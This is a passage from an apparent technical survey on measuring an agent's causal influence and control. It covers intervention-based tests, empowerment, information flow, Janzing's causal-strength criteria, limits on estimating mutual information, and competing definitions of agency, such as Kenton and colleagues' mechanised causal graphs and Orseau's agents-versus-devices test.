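An experiment would measure the left side, while the right side is calculated from the record. If the record has no cases of the hand staying beside the box, the right side is undefined for that action. If a hidden clock drives the hand, the right side is defined but has the wrong value.

A neural network will return a score even for an action that never occurs in the relevant states, so anyone using one should check how often each action occurs in those states before trusting the score.

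An agent can learn from a record of experiments it did not run. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads it. They trained an agent to imitate an expert who changed each of five linked variables in turn and then used the results to raise one of them. In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E. When the agent was later tested on systems in which D did affect E, it found the link through its own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward.

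The agent had learned how to experiment from the record, but it still had to intervene in each new system. Lampinen and colleagues used small systems without feedback loops and do not claim that passive learning works as well as active learning. In 2026, Su tested how much a language model gains from choosing its own interventions, as described below.

### The cost of real trials

If a robot moving at random touches a block once in 1,500 steps, collecting 100 contacts takes about 150,000 steps. At ten steps a second, that is just over four hours of continuous movement. A laboratory with one robot has to run it for that long, but a simulator can collect the contacts sooner by running many copies at once.

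A skilled agent reaches states where it has control much sooner than one that moves at random. At the rates of control in the arm task of Seitzer and colleagues, collecting 1,000 such states would take about 30,000 steps of random movement, but only 2,200 steps from an agent in training. However, a skilled agent tends to do the same thing each time it reaches such a state, which brings back the problem of the hand that always pushes.

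The hand can combine the two kinds of behaviour by going to the box deliberately and choosing its action there at random. How the hand got there does not matter, as long as the record describes the state fully, because the tests compare actions within a given state. The random paddle goals in the Chain of Interaction Skills serve a similar purpose.

Some trials do lasting damage, such as when an agent breaks a vase by pushing it off a shelf to find out whether it can. Chuck and colleagues mention driving and drone navigation as tasks in which interactions can be harmful. A car's most informative contacts would be collisions, but records of careful driving contain almost none.

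Ruling out control is more dangerous than showing it, because it requires a policy with full support, one that gives every available action a nonzero probability. An engineer can show that a robot can move a vase by comparing two gentle actions, such as a light touch and a withdrawal. But to show by experiment that the robot cannot knock the vase over, the engineer would have to include the most violent movements available.

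Some agents have no null action. A drone, for example, falls if it switches off its motors. Experiments on potential control can still compare any two safe actions, but to measure such an agent's actual control, the designer has to replace inaction with another baseline, such as hovering.

### Trials inside a learned model

A learned model can try an action without moving the robot. The cost then shifts to computation and to errors in the model. The tests need different numbers of imagined trials:

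| Test | What the model tries in one state | Amount of work |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled Effect Network | The action taken, with a learned normal outcome | One prediction |
| Causal action influence | 64 random actions, for one object | 64 predictions |
| Null test | Removal of each possible cause, for every object | n² comparisons for n objects |
| Detector trained on the null test's results | Nothing | One prediction |

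The shortcut that Corcoll and colleagues take, learning the normal outcome directly, matters most when actions are continuous, because nobody could try them all.

A test of causal action influence can miss real influence if it samples too few actions. If only one action in 100 would touch the object, there is a 53 per cent chance (0.99⁶⁴) that all 64 sampled actions miss it. Seitzer and colleagues found that detection on their test data stayed fairly good with few samples, but they suspect that more samples matter in borderline situations, a difference that average results don't show.

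The number of comparisons in the null test grows with the square of the number of objects. Each of n objects has n possible causes (the other n − 1 objects and the action), which makes n² comparisons. The 2023 robot-pushing task has 18 objects and would need 324 comparisons for each state, while Breakout has 104 and would need 10,816. Partly for this reason, Chuck and colleagues used a second network in 2025 that needs only a single pass.

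Imagined trials also need models trained on real data. The null test's models learned from 1 million recorded states in the artificial systems and 2 million in the physical simulations. Seitzer and colleagues report that training an arm with influence-based replay took about eight hours on three processor cores, compared with roughly four hours for the basic learning agent. In a simulator, the extra computing could cancel much of the benefit of learning from fewer steps. It is more worthwhile on a real robot, where each step takes time and wears out parts.

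More computation can't make up for variation missing from the record. A model trained only on cases where the hand pushes can still predict what the box will do when the hand rests, but that prediction is a guess. It may fit the ordinary box or the motorised one, depending on how the network extrapolates.

### Choosing which action to try

When real trials are expensive, an agent should not waste them. Seitzer and colleagues let their agent draw K actions at random and pick the one whose predicted outcome differs most from the average prediction:

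a* = the aᵢ with the largest D(p(x | s, aᵢ) ‖ (1/K) Σₖ p(x | s, aₖ))

Beside the box, this rule selects "right". Far from the box, where all the divergences are close to zero, the agent chooses at random.

They tested the rule in 2021 on the task of picking up an object and moving it to a goal. Exploratory actions made up 30 per cent of all actions, and the experimenters varied the share of these that followed the rule. Any share was better than none, and with the rule the agent needed about half as much experience to reach the same level of success. Rewarding the agent for being in states with high influence also helped. With a well-chosen weight, this reward brought the agent to a 60 per cent success rate four times as fast. A robot arm that received only this reward, and none for the task, learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the object and hold it in the air. Yuan and colleagues gave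 a similar reward to the walking robot they trained in 2025.

These are gains in learning a task, however, and the best action for learning may not be the best test of control. Staying can distinguish the ordinary box from the motorised one, but going right cannot, because both boxes would move. In a good diagnostic trial, the competing explanations predict different results, even if the action itself does nothing.

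Ensemble disagreement, which trains several models and sends the agent where their predictions differ, comes closer to this idea. In the 2021 comparison it was a workable alternative, but agents using it learned the task more slowly than agents using the influence-based methods. That result does not show which method would identify what the arm controls sooner.

Su (2026) compared intervention with observation in *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements*. In a simulated environment, three factors each produced one particular result when switched on, and the others produced nothing. A language model had to identify which factor caused a given result. In the active version, the model could also propose which factors to switch on or off. In the passive version, the factors changed at random at fixed intervals.

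The active version needed an average of 2.95 queries to the language model and the passive version 5.29, with a p-value of 0.02. No active run took more than 6 queries, while some passive runs took 15 or 16. (Su gives the number of trials as 20, but the averages and the test statistic fit 21.)

The design favours intervention in some ways and leaves its main advantage untested. Su counted only queries, so switching a factor did not add to the count. Waiting did not add to it either, because the program did not resubmit a state the model had already seen. More importantly, the passive observer watched factors that changed at random, so its record was as good as an experiment's, with varied conditions and no hidden common cause. The result shows that choosing trials can be faster than waiting for chance to supply them. If a useless factor had always come on with the true cause, the observer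 could not have told them apart after any number of queries, but an agent able to switch off just one of them could have.

### Empowerment per joule

Trials cost energy, and so does using the control they reveal. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose dividing the information that actions carry into later observations by the energy the actions use:

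η = max I(A; O) / E[c(A)]

Here A is a sequence of actions, O is the observation at the end of it, and c(A) is the energy the sequence uses, in joules. The maximum is over probability distributions on the action sequences. The result is in bits per joule.

Suppose a push costs the hand 1 joule more than resting, and the sensors show only the box. The ratio then depends heavily on whether we count the energy the hand uses while idle, which we can set at 1 joule per step:

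| Probability of a push | Information | Bits per extra joule | Bits per joule in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.382 | 0.959 bits | 2.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 bits | 4.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 8.08 | 0.08 |

The hand conveys at most 0.69 bits per joule of total energy. Per joule of extra energy there is no maximum, because the ratio keeps rising as pushes become rarer, even though the hand then conveys almost no information. Takahashi and Hayashi exclude action distributions that are expected to use no extra energy, but this does not stop the rise. They recognise that such ratios are sensitive when the extra energy is near zero, and prefer to report a curve of the most information available for each energy budget. For the hand, the curve gives 0.469 bits for 0.1 extra joules per step, 0.811 bits for 0.25, and 1 bit for 0.5 or more.

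The proposal assumes that anyone reporting empowerment per joule also states the horizon, the sensor's resolution and which energy flows count. By default, Takahashi and Hayashi count the energy used for computing, sensing and communication as well as movement. Figures are comparable only between systems measured by the same rules. The paper does not measure empowerment per joule. Its numerical example is about how much better a larger language model compresses text for the extra energy spent training it.

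The formula also assumes that the effects of the actions are already known. It leaves out the energy a robot uses over 150,000 steps to learn them, unless someone spreads that energy over later use. Joules also measure effort rather than harm. Tipping a vase off a shelf, for example, may take less energy than pushing the box one cell.

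## Estimating the size of an agent's influence

Energy measures the agent's effort, not how much its action changes the environment. The earlier tests measure that change, but in different units. Comparing the outcome with a baseline gives a displacement, measured in cells for the box. Comparing passive and active models gives a gain in log-likelihood, measured in nats. Causal action influence and empowerment are amounts of information, while the Wasserstein distance between outcome distributions is measured in cells. These measures can rank the same two influences differently.

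### A push of ten cells

Suppose a push now moves the box ten cells instead of one. Suppose also that a push moves a second box ten cells, but only one time in ten.

| Measure, with the hand beside the box | One-cell push | Ten-cell push | Ten-cell push that works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement, going right instead of staying | 1 cell | 10 cells | 1 cell |
| Wasserstein distance for going right | 0.67 cells | 6.67 cells | 0.67 cells |
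| Agency gain | 0.22 square cells | 22.2 square cells | 0.22 square cells |
| Causal action influence | 0.637 nats | 0.637 nats | 0.038 nats |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.055 bits |

Displacement and Wasserstein distance grow tenfold with the longer push, and agency gain grows a hundredfold because it squares the errors. Information does not change, because it depends on the probabilities of the outcomes and whether we can tell them apart, not on how far apart they are. Anyone who sees that the box has moved knows that the hand went right, whether the box moved one cell or ten.

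The unreliable push moves the box as far on average as the one-cell push, but the result gives much less information about whether the agent pushed, because a box that stays still may well have been pushed.

Wasserstein distance can also detect changes that don't affect the average. If a kick sends the box one cell left or right with equal probability, the average displacement is zero, but the Wasserstein distance from resting is one cell. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) likewise criticize average effects for missing any change in a distribution that doesn't shift its mean. Kullback-Leibler divergence detects the kick but doesn't measure its size. The divergence of the kick from resting is infinite whether the kick sends the box one cell or a thousand.

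Distances have a different drawback, which is that they depend on a choice of scale. Comparing a box moved three cells with a dial turned 20 degrees requires deciding how many degrees equal a cell. For the simulated infant's 64-number images, the network that compressed the images set the scale. Doubling one of those numbers in every image would change the distances but not the information.

### Gains in log-likelihood

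A Gaussian model with mean μ and standard deviation σ gives an outcome y the log density

−(y − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln(σ√(2π))

Suppose the passive and active models have the same σ. The active model's mean is exactly at the outcome, and the passive model's mean misses it by a distance d. The second term cancels, so the gain is

d² / (2σ²)

For a shift of 0.1, this is 0.5 nats if σ is 0.1 and 50 nats if σ is 0.01. The object moved equally far in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from the models' precision.

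A fixed threshold on the gain is therefore a threshold on displacement relative to σ. Chuck and colleagues (2025) required a gain of more than 1 for the null test. If the spreads are equal, the object has to move more than 1.41σ from where it would otherwise have been. That distance is 0.14 for the less precise models and 0.014 for the more precise ones.

The gain can also be large when the suspected cause makes the prediction more certain without shifting it. If both models centre their predictions on the outcome, but σ is 0.1 for the passive model and 0.01 for the active one, the gain is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

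Changing the unit of length shifts both log densities but doesn't change the gain. Going from metres to centimetres lowers each log density by ln 100, or about 4.6, for every coordinate. The two-threshold rule of 2023 compares each log density with its own fixed threshold, so the thresholds would have to change with the unit. Chuck and colleagues set them according to how random the environment is.

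### Signal and noise

When observations are noisy, information does depend on distance. Suppose the agent's actions shift an outcome by amounts drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance S, and independent Gaussian noise with variance N is added. The mutual information between action and outcome is

I = ½ ln(1 + S/N)

This is also the capacity of the channel if the variance of the shifts cannot exceed S. The two-box water-filling example applied the same formula to each box.

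| Signal-to-noise ratio S/N | Share of the outcome's variance due to the action | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.005 nats |
| 1 | 50% | 0.347 nats |
| 100 | 99% | 2.31 nats |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 4.61 nats |

Each row multiplies the shifts by ten, and so their variance by a hundred. When the shifts start out smaller than the noise, this increases the information about 70-fold, but when they are already much larger than the noise, it adds only ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

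The ten-cell push carried no more information than the one-cell push because the observer could see every cell exactly and detect either move with certainty. If the sensor blurred positions by several cells, the longer push would carry more information.

Empowerment has no finite value in a continuous system without noise. Jung and colleagues point out that if every action leads to a distinct state, empowerment is always at its maximum, so they added a little Gaussian noise to their deterministic simulations. The linear-Gaussian method also adds Gaussian noise. Halving the standard deviation of the noise adds about 0.69 nats of empowerment per coordinate where the signal is strong. An empowerment value for such a system therefore means little unless the noise is reported with it, although comparisons between states under the same noise are still useful.

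### Information flow and causal strength

Information measures the size of a causal influence only if the probabilities describe interventions. When a hidden clock drove both the hand and the lamp, they shared 0.368 nats although neither affected the other. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, therefore replaced observed probabilities with interventional ones:

I(A → Y) = Σₐ p(a) Σ_y p(y | do(a)) ln [p(y | do(a)) / Σₐ′ p(a′) p(y | do(a′))]

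This information flow is zero from the hand to the lamp and 0.637 nats from the hand to the box. Empowerment is its maximum value over all choices of p(a).

Transfer entropy measures how much one series' past tells us about another's next value when we already know the second series' own past. It equals the average gain of a perfect active model, which uses both pasts, over a perfect passive model, which uses only the second series' past. Suppose two switches start in opposite positions, and at each step each copies the other's position. Both then alternate between on and off. Each switch's own past predicts it perfectly, so transfer entropy is zero in both directions. But setting one switch by hand would determine the other's next position, so the information flow is one bit in each direction.

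Two switches that had no effect on each other and flipped at every step would produce the same record, so observation alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Transfer entropy would again be zero, and so would information flow.

Janzing and colleagues show that transfer entropy still fails as a measure of influence when the copying is imperfect. If each switch copies wrongly one time in ten, transfer entropy is 0.21 bits, and the mutual information between one switch's position and the other's next position is 0.53 bits. If errors occur one time in 100, the mutual information rises to 0.92 bits, as it should when copying is more accurate, but transfer entropy falls to 0.06 bits.

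Janzing and colleagues proposed five criteria for the strength of an arrow in a causal graph:

1. If an arrow has zero strength, the graph without it still fits the independences in the data.
2. If the arrow from X to Y is the only link between them and Y has no other direct cause, its strength is the mutual information I(X; Y).
3. The strength depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together.
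4. The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other direct causes.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength together, so does every smaller set taken from it.

Their own measure satisfies all five. It treats the arrow as a wire, cuts it, and feeds the open end with random values of X drawn in their usual proportions. The strength is the divergence of the original distribution from the one after the cut. With Z standing for Y's other direct causes, this is

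C(X → Y) = Σ P(x, y, z) ln [P(y | x, z) / Σₓ′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)]

The paper illustrates the cut with a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection means giving out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or wishes.

The rigged ball shows why average effects fail these criteria. The hand's average effect on the ball is zero, and so are mutual information and information flow. But once the graph includes the coin that decides how the ball responds, deleting the arrow from the hand would contradict the data, and the causal strength is 0.637 nats. Information flow is also 0.637 nats if we hold the coin fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) interprets this version as a controlled direct effect.

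However, holding other variables fixed can hide an agent's influence. Suppose the hand is beside the ordinary box and follows the lamp policy, going right after a flash and otherwise staying. Holding the lamp fixed also fixes the hand's action, so the information flow from the action to the box and their mutual information given the lamp are both zero. If the lamp flashes half the time, causal strength is ln 2 nats, or one bit, because after the cut the box would move half the time whether or not the lamp had flashed.

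Causal action influence meets the criteria if the policy does not depend on the state. Seitzer and colleagues prove that its average over states then equals the causal strength of the arrow from the action to the object. Cutting that arrow replaces the action with a random draw from the policy's overall distribution. When the policy is the same in every state, the formula for causal action influence already does this by averaging over actions. Their uniform policy satisfies the condition, but the lamp policy does not.

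The equality holds only for the average over states. Causal strength is therefore small when contact is rare, as is the average gain in log-likelihood on the long row.

Overdetermination also produces odd results for causal strength. Suppose the hand's command reaches a motor over three wires, and the motor does what the majority indicate. Cutting any one wire changes nothing, so each has zero strength, but cutting all three removes one bit. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) accepts that the measure satisfies the criteria but denies that it shows how much each cause contributes to an outcome, which the measure was not designed to do. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) offers another measure that satisfies the criteria without perturbing the system, but analyses only networks with several inputs and one output.

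Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every sensible measure must meet their criteria. They prefer mutual information to channel capacity because capacity can depend on rare actions, whose effects are hard to estimate from sparse data. This is a good reason for measuring the influence of the agent's usual behaviour with mutual information, but a poor one when measuring potential control, which may depend on those rare actions.

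### Errors in the estimates

These comparisons assume we know the probabilities. In practice we have to estimate them, and some estimators cannot return a large value even when the agent's influence is large.

The estimator of Seitzer and colleagues cannot exceed ln K, where K is the number of predictions it averages. Each prediction has a weight of 1/K in the average, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most K. For K = 64, the cap is 4.16 nats. In a Gaussian channel, the true value reaches 4.16 nats at a signal-to-noise ratio of 4,095, when the action's effects spread about 64 times as widely as the noise. Stronger influences can't raise the estimate any further, which can distort a ranking of strong influences but doesn't matter if we only want to know whether the score is above a low threshold.

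More data does not fully remove these limits. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that a lower bound that holds with 99 per cent confidence for every distribution will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats, where N is the number of samples. For a million samples, that limit is 32.6 nats.

Their argument is simplest for divergence. Take two distributions P and Q, and replace a fraction 1/N of Q with P. The divergence of P from this mixture is at most ln N, by the same reasoning as for the cap. But there is at least a one-in-four chance that N samples from the mixture contain nothing from P and so look just like samples from Q. A method that must be right about the mixture therefore cannot safely report more than ln N for Q. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) concludes that the number of samples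 must grow exponentially with the mutual information. The limit doesn't matter for a value as small as the box's 0.637 nats, but it could matter for a robot with many joints and a camera.

A variational bound can be loose because the decoder is poor, long before such limits apply. Suppose the three actions are equally likely, and a decoder gives "right" a probability of 0.8 when the box moves and 0.1 when it does not, dividing the rest equally between the other two actions. The bound is then 0.49 nats instead of 0.637.

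When the influence is large, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. This means comparing the average losses of a passive and an active model, so the estimate can again be too high or too low. In their synthetic experiments, it still did better than the lower bounds they tested.

A faulty model can also bias causal action influence in either direction, for example by getting the noise wrong. Suppose the action's effects and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.1, so the true value is 0.347 nats. A network that estimates the noise at 0.01 would give 2.31 nats, and one that estimates it at 1 would give 0.005. Both networks could predict the average effect of every action perfectly, so checking those predictions would not reveal the error.

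Causal strength is no easier to estimate. Janzing and colleagues found significant bias in their estimates for some arrows even with two variables and 1,000 samples. They note that this bias would be hard to correct because it depends on the distributions. In a continuous version of the two switches, the true strength grows without limit as the noise shrinks, and their estimates had large errors when the noise was low.

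### Choosing a unit

The single-step gain in log-likelihood works well for detecting contact because it compares a movement with the usual noise. A nudge of a hundredth of a cell can be strong evidence of contact if the object normally lies still, but worthless as evidence if the object shakes. The gain therefore should not be used to measure the size of the effect. In 2023, Chuck and colleagues used log-likelihoods only to detect interactions. They then measured how far each feature of the object ended up from the passive prediction, and treated only features with a large average difference as controllable. In Breakout, the paddle changes the ball's velocity on contact, but has hardly changed its position one step later.

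Measuring influence as information is better for comparing situations, such as deciding where a robot should practise. It puts influence over a box's position and influence over a lamp's brightness on the same scale without converting between their units, provided that the sensor noise and the distribution of actions are the same in each comparison.

Neither unit is suitable for judging consequences. Suppose a vase stands at the edge of a shelf, and the hand can move it one cell inwards or one cell over the edge. Both moves are equally predictable and equally long, so neither predictability nor displacement distinguishes them. A scale that places a broken vase far from an intact one would distinguish them, like the deviation measures in research on side effects.

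Wasserstein distance can use a scale of how much outcomes differ. If an intact vase and a broken one are 100 apart, an action that raises the chance of a breakage from 0 to 1 per cent is 1 away from leaving the vase alone. If the agent takes that action half the time and otherwise leaves the vase alone, the mutual information between its choice and the breakage is only 0.003 nats, which most detectors would ignore. Someone who knows what the vase is worth has to set the figure of 100.

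## Whether causal influence is enough for agency

Even a perfect measurement of a thing's causal influence would not settle whether it is an agent. A falling rock that knocks the box ten cells along the row has as large an effect as a hand that pushes it equally far, and a thermostat changes the temperature of a room many times a day. Few people would call the rock an agent, and opinions about the thermostat differ.

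Influence seems necessary for agency, because a system whose outputs changed nothing could not achieve any goal. Empowerment also requires that the system have alternatives. This excludes the rock, which can only fall and so has zero empowerment, but not the thermostat. The heater can be on or off, and the two settings lead to different temperatures, so the thermostat can have up to one bit of empowerment over the room. The hand that picks its actions at random also has one bit over the box, although it would be odd to say that the hand was trying to move the box.

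### Acting differently in a different world

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. A firm fits this definition because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

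Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse decides to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. Its position (X) matches its decision with probability p = 0.75 and is otherwise the opposite. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. Going right succeeds with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

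and going left succeeds with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. An ordinary causal graph of this situation is D → X → U. The same graph would fit a clockwork mouse that always goes right.

To tell such cases apart, Kenton and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on its direct causes. X̃ is the chance of slipping, Ũ is the rule for placing the cheese, and D̃ is the mouse's decision rule. A graph that includes both the variables and their mechanisms is called a mechanised causal graph. If experimenters change q to 0.1, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A live mouse that discovers this will start going left, so the graph needs an arrow from Ũ to D̃. The clockwork mouse behaves as before, so its graph has no such arrow.

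Causal models usually leave out arrows between mechanisms, because physical laws do not adjust to one another. For example, altitude affects air temperature in the same way in every country. In this framework, an arrow between mechanisms can be a sign of an agent.

The experiments have to change rules as well as single events. In an object-level intervention, the experimenter moves the cheese on one run, after the mouse has settled on a policy. The mouse can't know about the change, so it goes right as usual. In a mechanism intervention, the experimenter makes the same change on every run and gives the mouse time to learn about it before measuring its new policy. This differs from a test of control, in which the experimenter changes the action and checks whether the box changes, because here the experimenter changes what the actions do and checks whether the mouse acts differently.

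The discovery procedure has three steps:

1. For every pair of variables, mechanisms included, hold all the others fixed and vary one of the pair. Draw an arrow if the distribution of the other changes.
2. Take each arrow from one mechanism, W̃, to another, Ṽ. Label it "terminal" if Ṽ still responds to W̃ when nothing depends on W any more, but stops responding when nothing depends on V.
3. Classify V as a decision if Ṽ receives a terminal arrow, and W as a utility if W̃ sends one. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

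The second step separates goals from means. If getting the cheese no longer depended on the mouse's position, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the chance of slipping on the ice. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ is therefore not terminal, but the arrow from Ũ to D̃ is, so the procedure identifies the cheese as the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies decisions, utilities and agents, but only under strong assumptions. Agents must choose the best policy after every change and never switch without a reason, and the experimenters must be able to impose any rule on any variable. Without these assumptions, the procedure can wrongly label something a decision. It also merges a person and a robot into one agent if they have the same utility.

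The mouse example has only three variables and their three mechanisms, but that still makes 30 ordered pairs to test. Each pair must be tested under many settings of the other four variables, and the mouse may have to relearn after every change. In the discussion of zac_kenton's Alignment Forum post, Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, says the paper's main value is conceptual clarification and that practical algorithms are almost beside the point.

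### The rock, the thermostat and the hand

The rock fails the test because it would not fall differently to achieve a particular result, however its surroundings changed. For the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools. The existing thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the device would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. They make the same distinction for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer changes.

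Suppose we swap the effects of two actions in the running example, so that staying moves the box and going right doesn't. The random hand still chooses each action with probability 1/3, so it is not an agent by this definition, even though it has one bit of empowerment over the box both before and after the swap. Another hand gets a reward whenever the box moves, and has learned to go right. After the swap it learns to stay, so it is an agent, with the action as its decision and the reward as its utility.

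A third hand has a motor that only drives it to the right. Before the swap, its record is identical to the trained hand's, so no analysis of that record could tell the two apart.

The definition still requires influence. Suppose a hand is rewarded when the ball rolls, whatever the hand does. Raising the ball's chance of rolling from 50 to 90 per cent would not make any action better than another, so the hand has no reason to adapt and the procedure finds no decision. The proof assumes that every decision can affect one of the agent's utilities. Kenton and colleagues describe a game that breaks this assumption. One player's choice affects only the other player's reward, but the other's reply affects the first player's reward. The procedure does not identify the first player's choice as a decision.

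Later work has built on the definition. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows how much an agent's adaptation reveals about its environment. In one simulation, a doctor treats patients who may have either of two diseases that an observer cannot see. The observer cures one disease throughout the population, watches how the doctor's treatment policy changes, and from this can work out how often the diseases occur together and whether one causes the other. This worked fairly well even when the doctor sometimes chose the worse treatment. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for what it calls functional agency, which concerns what a system does, not whether it has experiences.

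### Goal-directed and mechanical descriptions

A less demanding approach needs only a record of behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask which of two kinds of description predicts a system's actions better. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Each kind is a weighted mixture of many specific descriptions. If M_d and M_g are the probabilities that the device and agent mixtures give to the observed actions, and the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

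P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this with a falling stone and a thermostat. Newton's laws directly predict the stone's parabolic path, while describing the stone as aiming for the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

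Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid world with four balloons as possible goals. The device descriptions could use only the system's last move and what was in front of it. The table gives the negative log probability that each mixture assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
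| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Changes balloon on the way, one fixed goal assumed | 64.5 | 92.1 | Device |
| Same path, changes of goal allowed | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92 per cent) |

On the direct path to a balloon, the difference of 6.9 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable as the device description. The result depends heavily on which descriptions are allowed. For the path that changes direction, it reverses if the agent description allows the goal to change.

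Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does, so it can mistake an accidentally successful system for an agent. The hand with the one-way motor confirms this. Suppose it pushes the box ten times. If its goal is to keep the box moving right and it makes mistakes at an unknown rate ε, with all rates equally likely, the probability of ten pushes is

∫₀¹ (1 − ε)¹⁰ dε = 1/11

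If the hand is a device with unknown probabilities for its three actions, and all combinations of those probabilities are equally likely, the probability of the data is 2 × 10!/12! = 1/66. The agent description makes the data six times as probable, so the calculated probability that the hand is an agent is 86 per cent. After 100 pushes, this figure rises to 98 per cent, so more data of the same kind makes the mistake worse.

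A defender could answer that the set of devices was badly chosen. If half of the device mixture's weight goes to devices that repeat a single action forever, the probability that the hand is a device is 66 per cent after ten pushes. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge, and call the probability subjective.

The definitions also conflict over AlphaGo's policy network, which maps each position in the board game Go to a move without searching ahead. Orseau and colleagues consider it a good candidate for an agent description, because "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its weights. Under the definition of Kenton and colleagues, a trained and frozen network would generally not be an agent, because its moves would stay the same if the rules of the game changed.

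### Influence in both directions

A system that adapts must itself be open to influence. In 2025 David Abel and colleagues proposed plasticity as the counterpart of empowerment. Empowerment concerns how far actions can affect later observations, and plasticity how far observations can affect later actions. Directed information, the quantity that closed-loop empowerment maximises, measures the first flow, I(A → O). Exchanging actions and observations, and counting only the observations made before each action, gives the second:

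I(O → A) = Σₜ I(O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁; Aₜ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁)

Abel and colleagues derive a trade-off between the two flows. In any interaction, the flows add up to the mutual information between the sequence of actions and the sequence of observations, which cannot exceed the information that the actions can carry.

For example, suppose the hand is beside the box and either goes right or stays, so each action carries at most one bit. Before each step the hand detects whether the lamp has flashed, which happens half the time. Three policies divide that bit differently:

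| Policy | Lamp to hand | Hand to box | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the lamp and chooses at random | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Follows the lamp nine times in ten | 0.531 bits | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Always follows the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The hand that always follows the lamp still pushes the box after every flash. The flow from the hand to the box is zero because anyone who saw the lamp could already predict the push. However, the hand's channel capacity is one bit because it could have acted differently. The trade-off therefore limits how an agent uses its influence under a given policy, but not what it could do if its policy changed.

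A score based on the flow from actions to observations would fall as an agent became more responsive, even though responsiveness is part of what separates an agent from a rock. Adding the two flows would hide the difference, because all three policies have the same total. Plasticity isn't enough for agency either. A thermostat's output depends entirely on the temperature, but the thermostat would respond the same way if its heater cooled the room.

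### The frame of reference

Abel and colleagues also argued in 2025 that agency is relative to a frame of reference. Part of the frame is the boundary between the agent and its environment. In the running example, moving this boundary changes one-step empowerment even though every object behaves exactly as before:

| What belongs to the agent | What belongs to the environment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
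| The controller that chooses the actions | Hand, box and ball | 1.585 bits |
| The controller and the hand | Box and ball | 1 bit |
| The controller, the hand and the box | Ball | 0 bits |

The arithmetic in every row is correct. A control score is incomplete without a specified boundary between agent and environment, just as a speed is incomplete without a reference point. This doesn't make the score subjective, because two people who agree on the boundary, the sensor and the horizon should still get the same result.

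Where the boundary is drawn can also determine whether there is an agent at all. Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat as part of an agent only if the boundary includes its designers. They point out that the choice of variables has a similar effect. If the model of the trained hand omits the reward, the procedure labels the box's movement as the utility. If the model instead omits the controller's command but includes the hand's movement, the procedure labels that movement as the decision.

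A commenter on the LessWrong post of Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* adds that the formalism does not determine which variables count as mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues criticise an earlier paper for drawing a decision rule as an ordinary variable, but the commenter argues that their own example of a content recommender treats a model of the user as an ordinary variable when it is really a mechanism. The distinction matters in practice because the experiments in which the agent can adapt are the ones that change mechanisms.

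### What an agent could do, and what it believes it could do

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, set a higher standard for agency. An agent's actions must come from its beliefs and desires and follow rationally from them, and an observer must be able to trace the actions back to those causes. They use empowerment to compare degrees of agency, and distinguish several versions of it.

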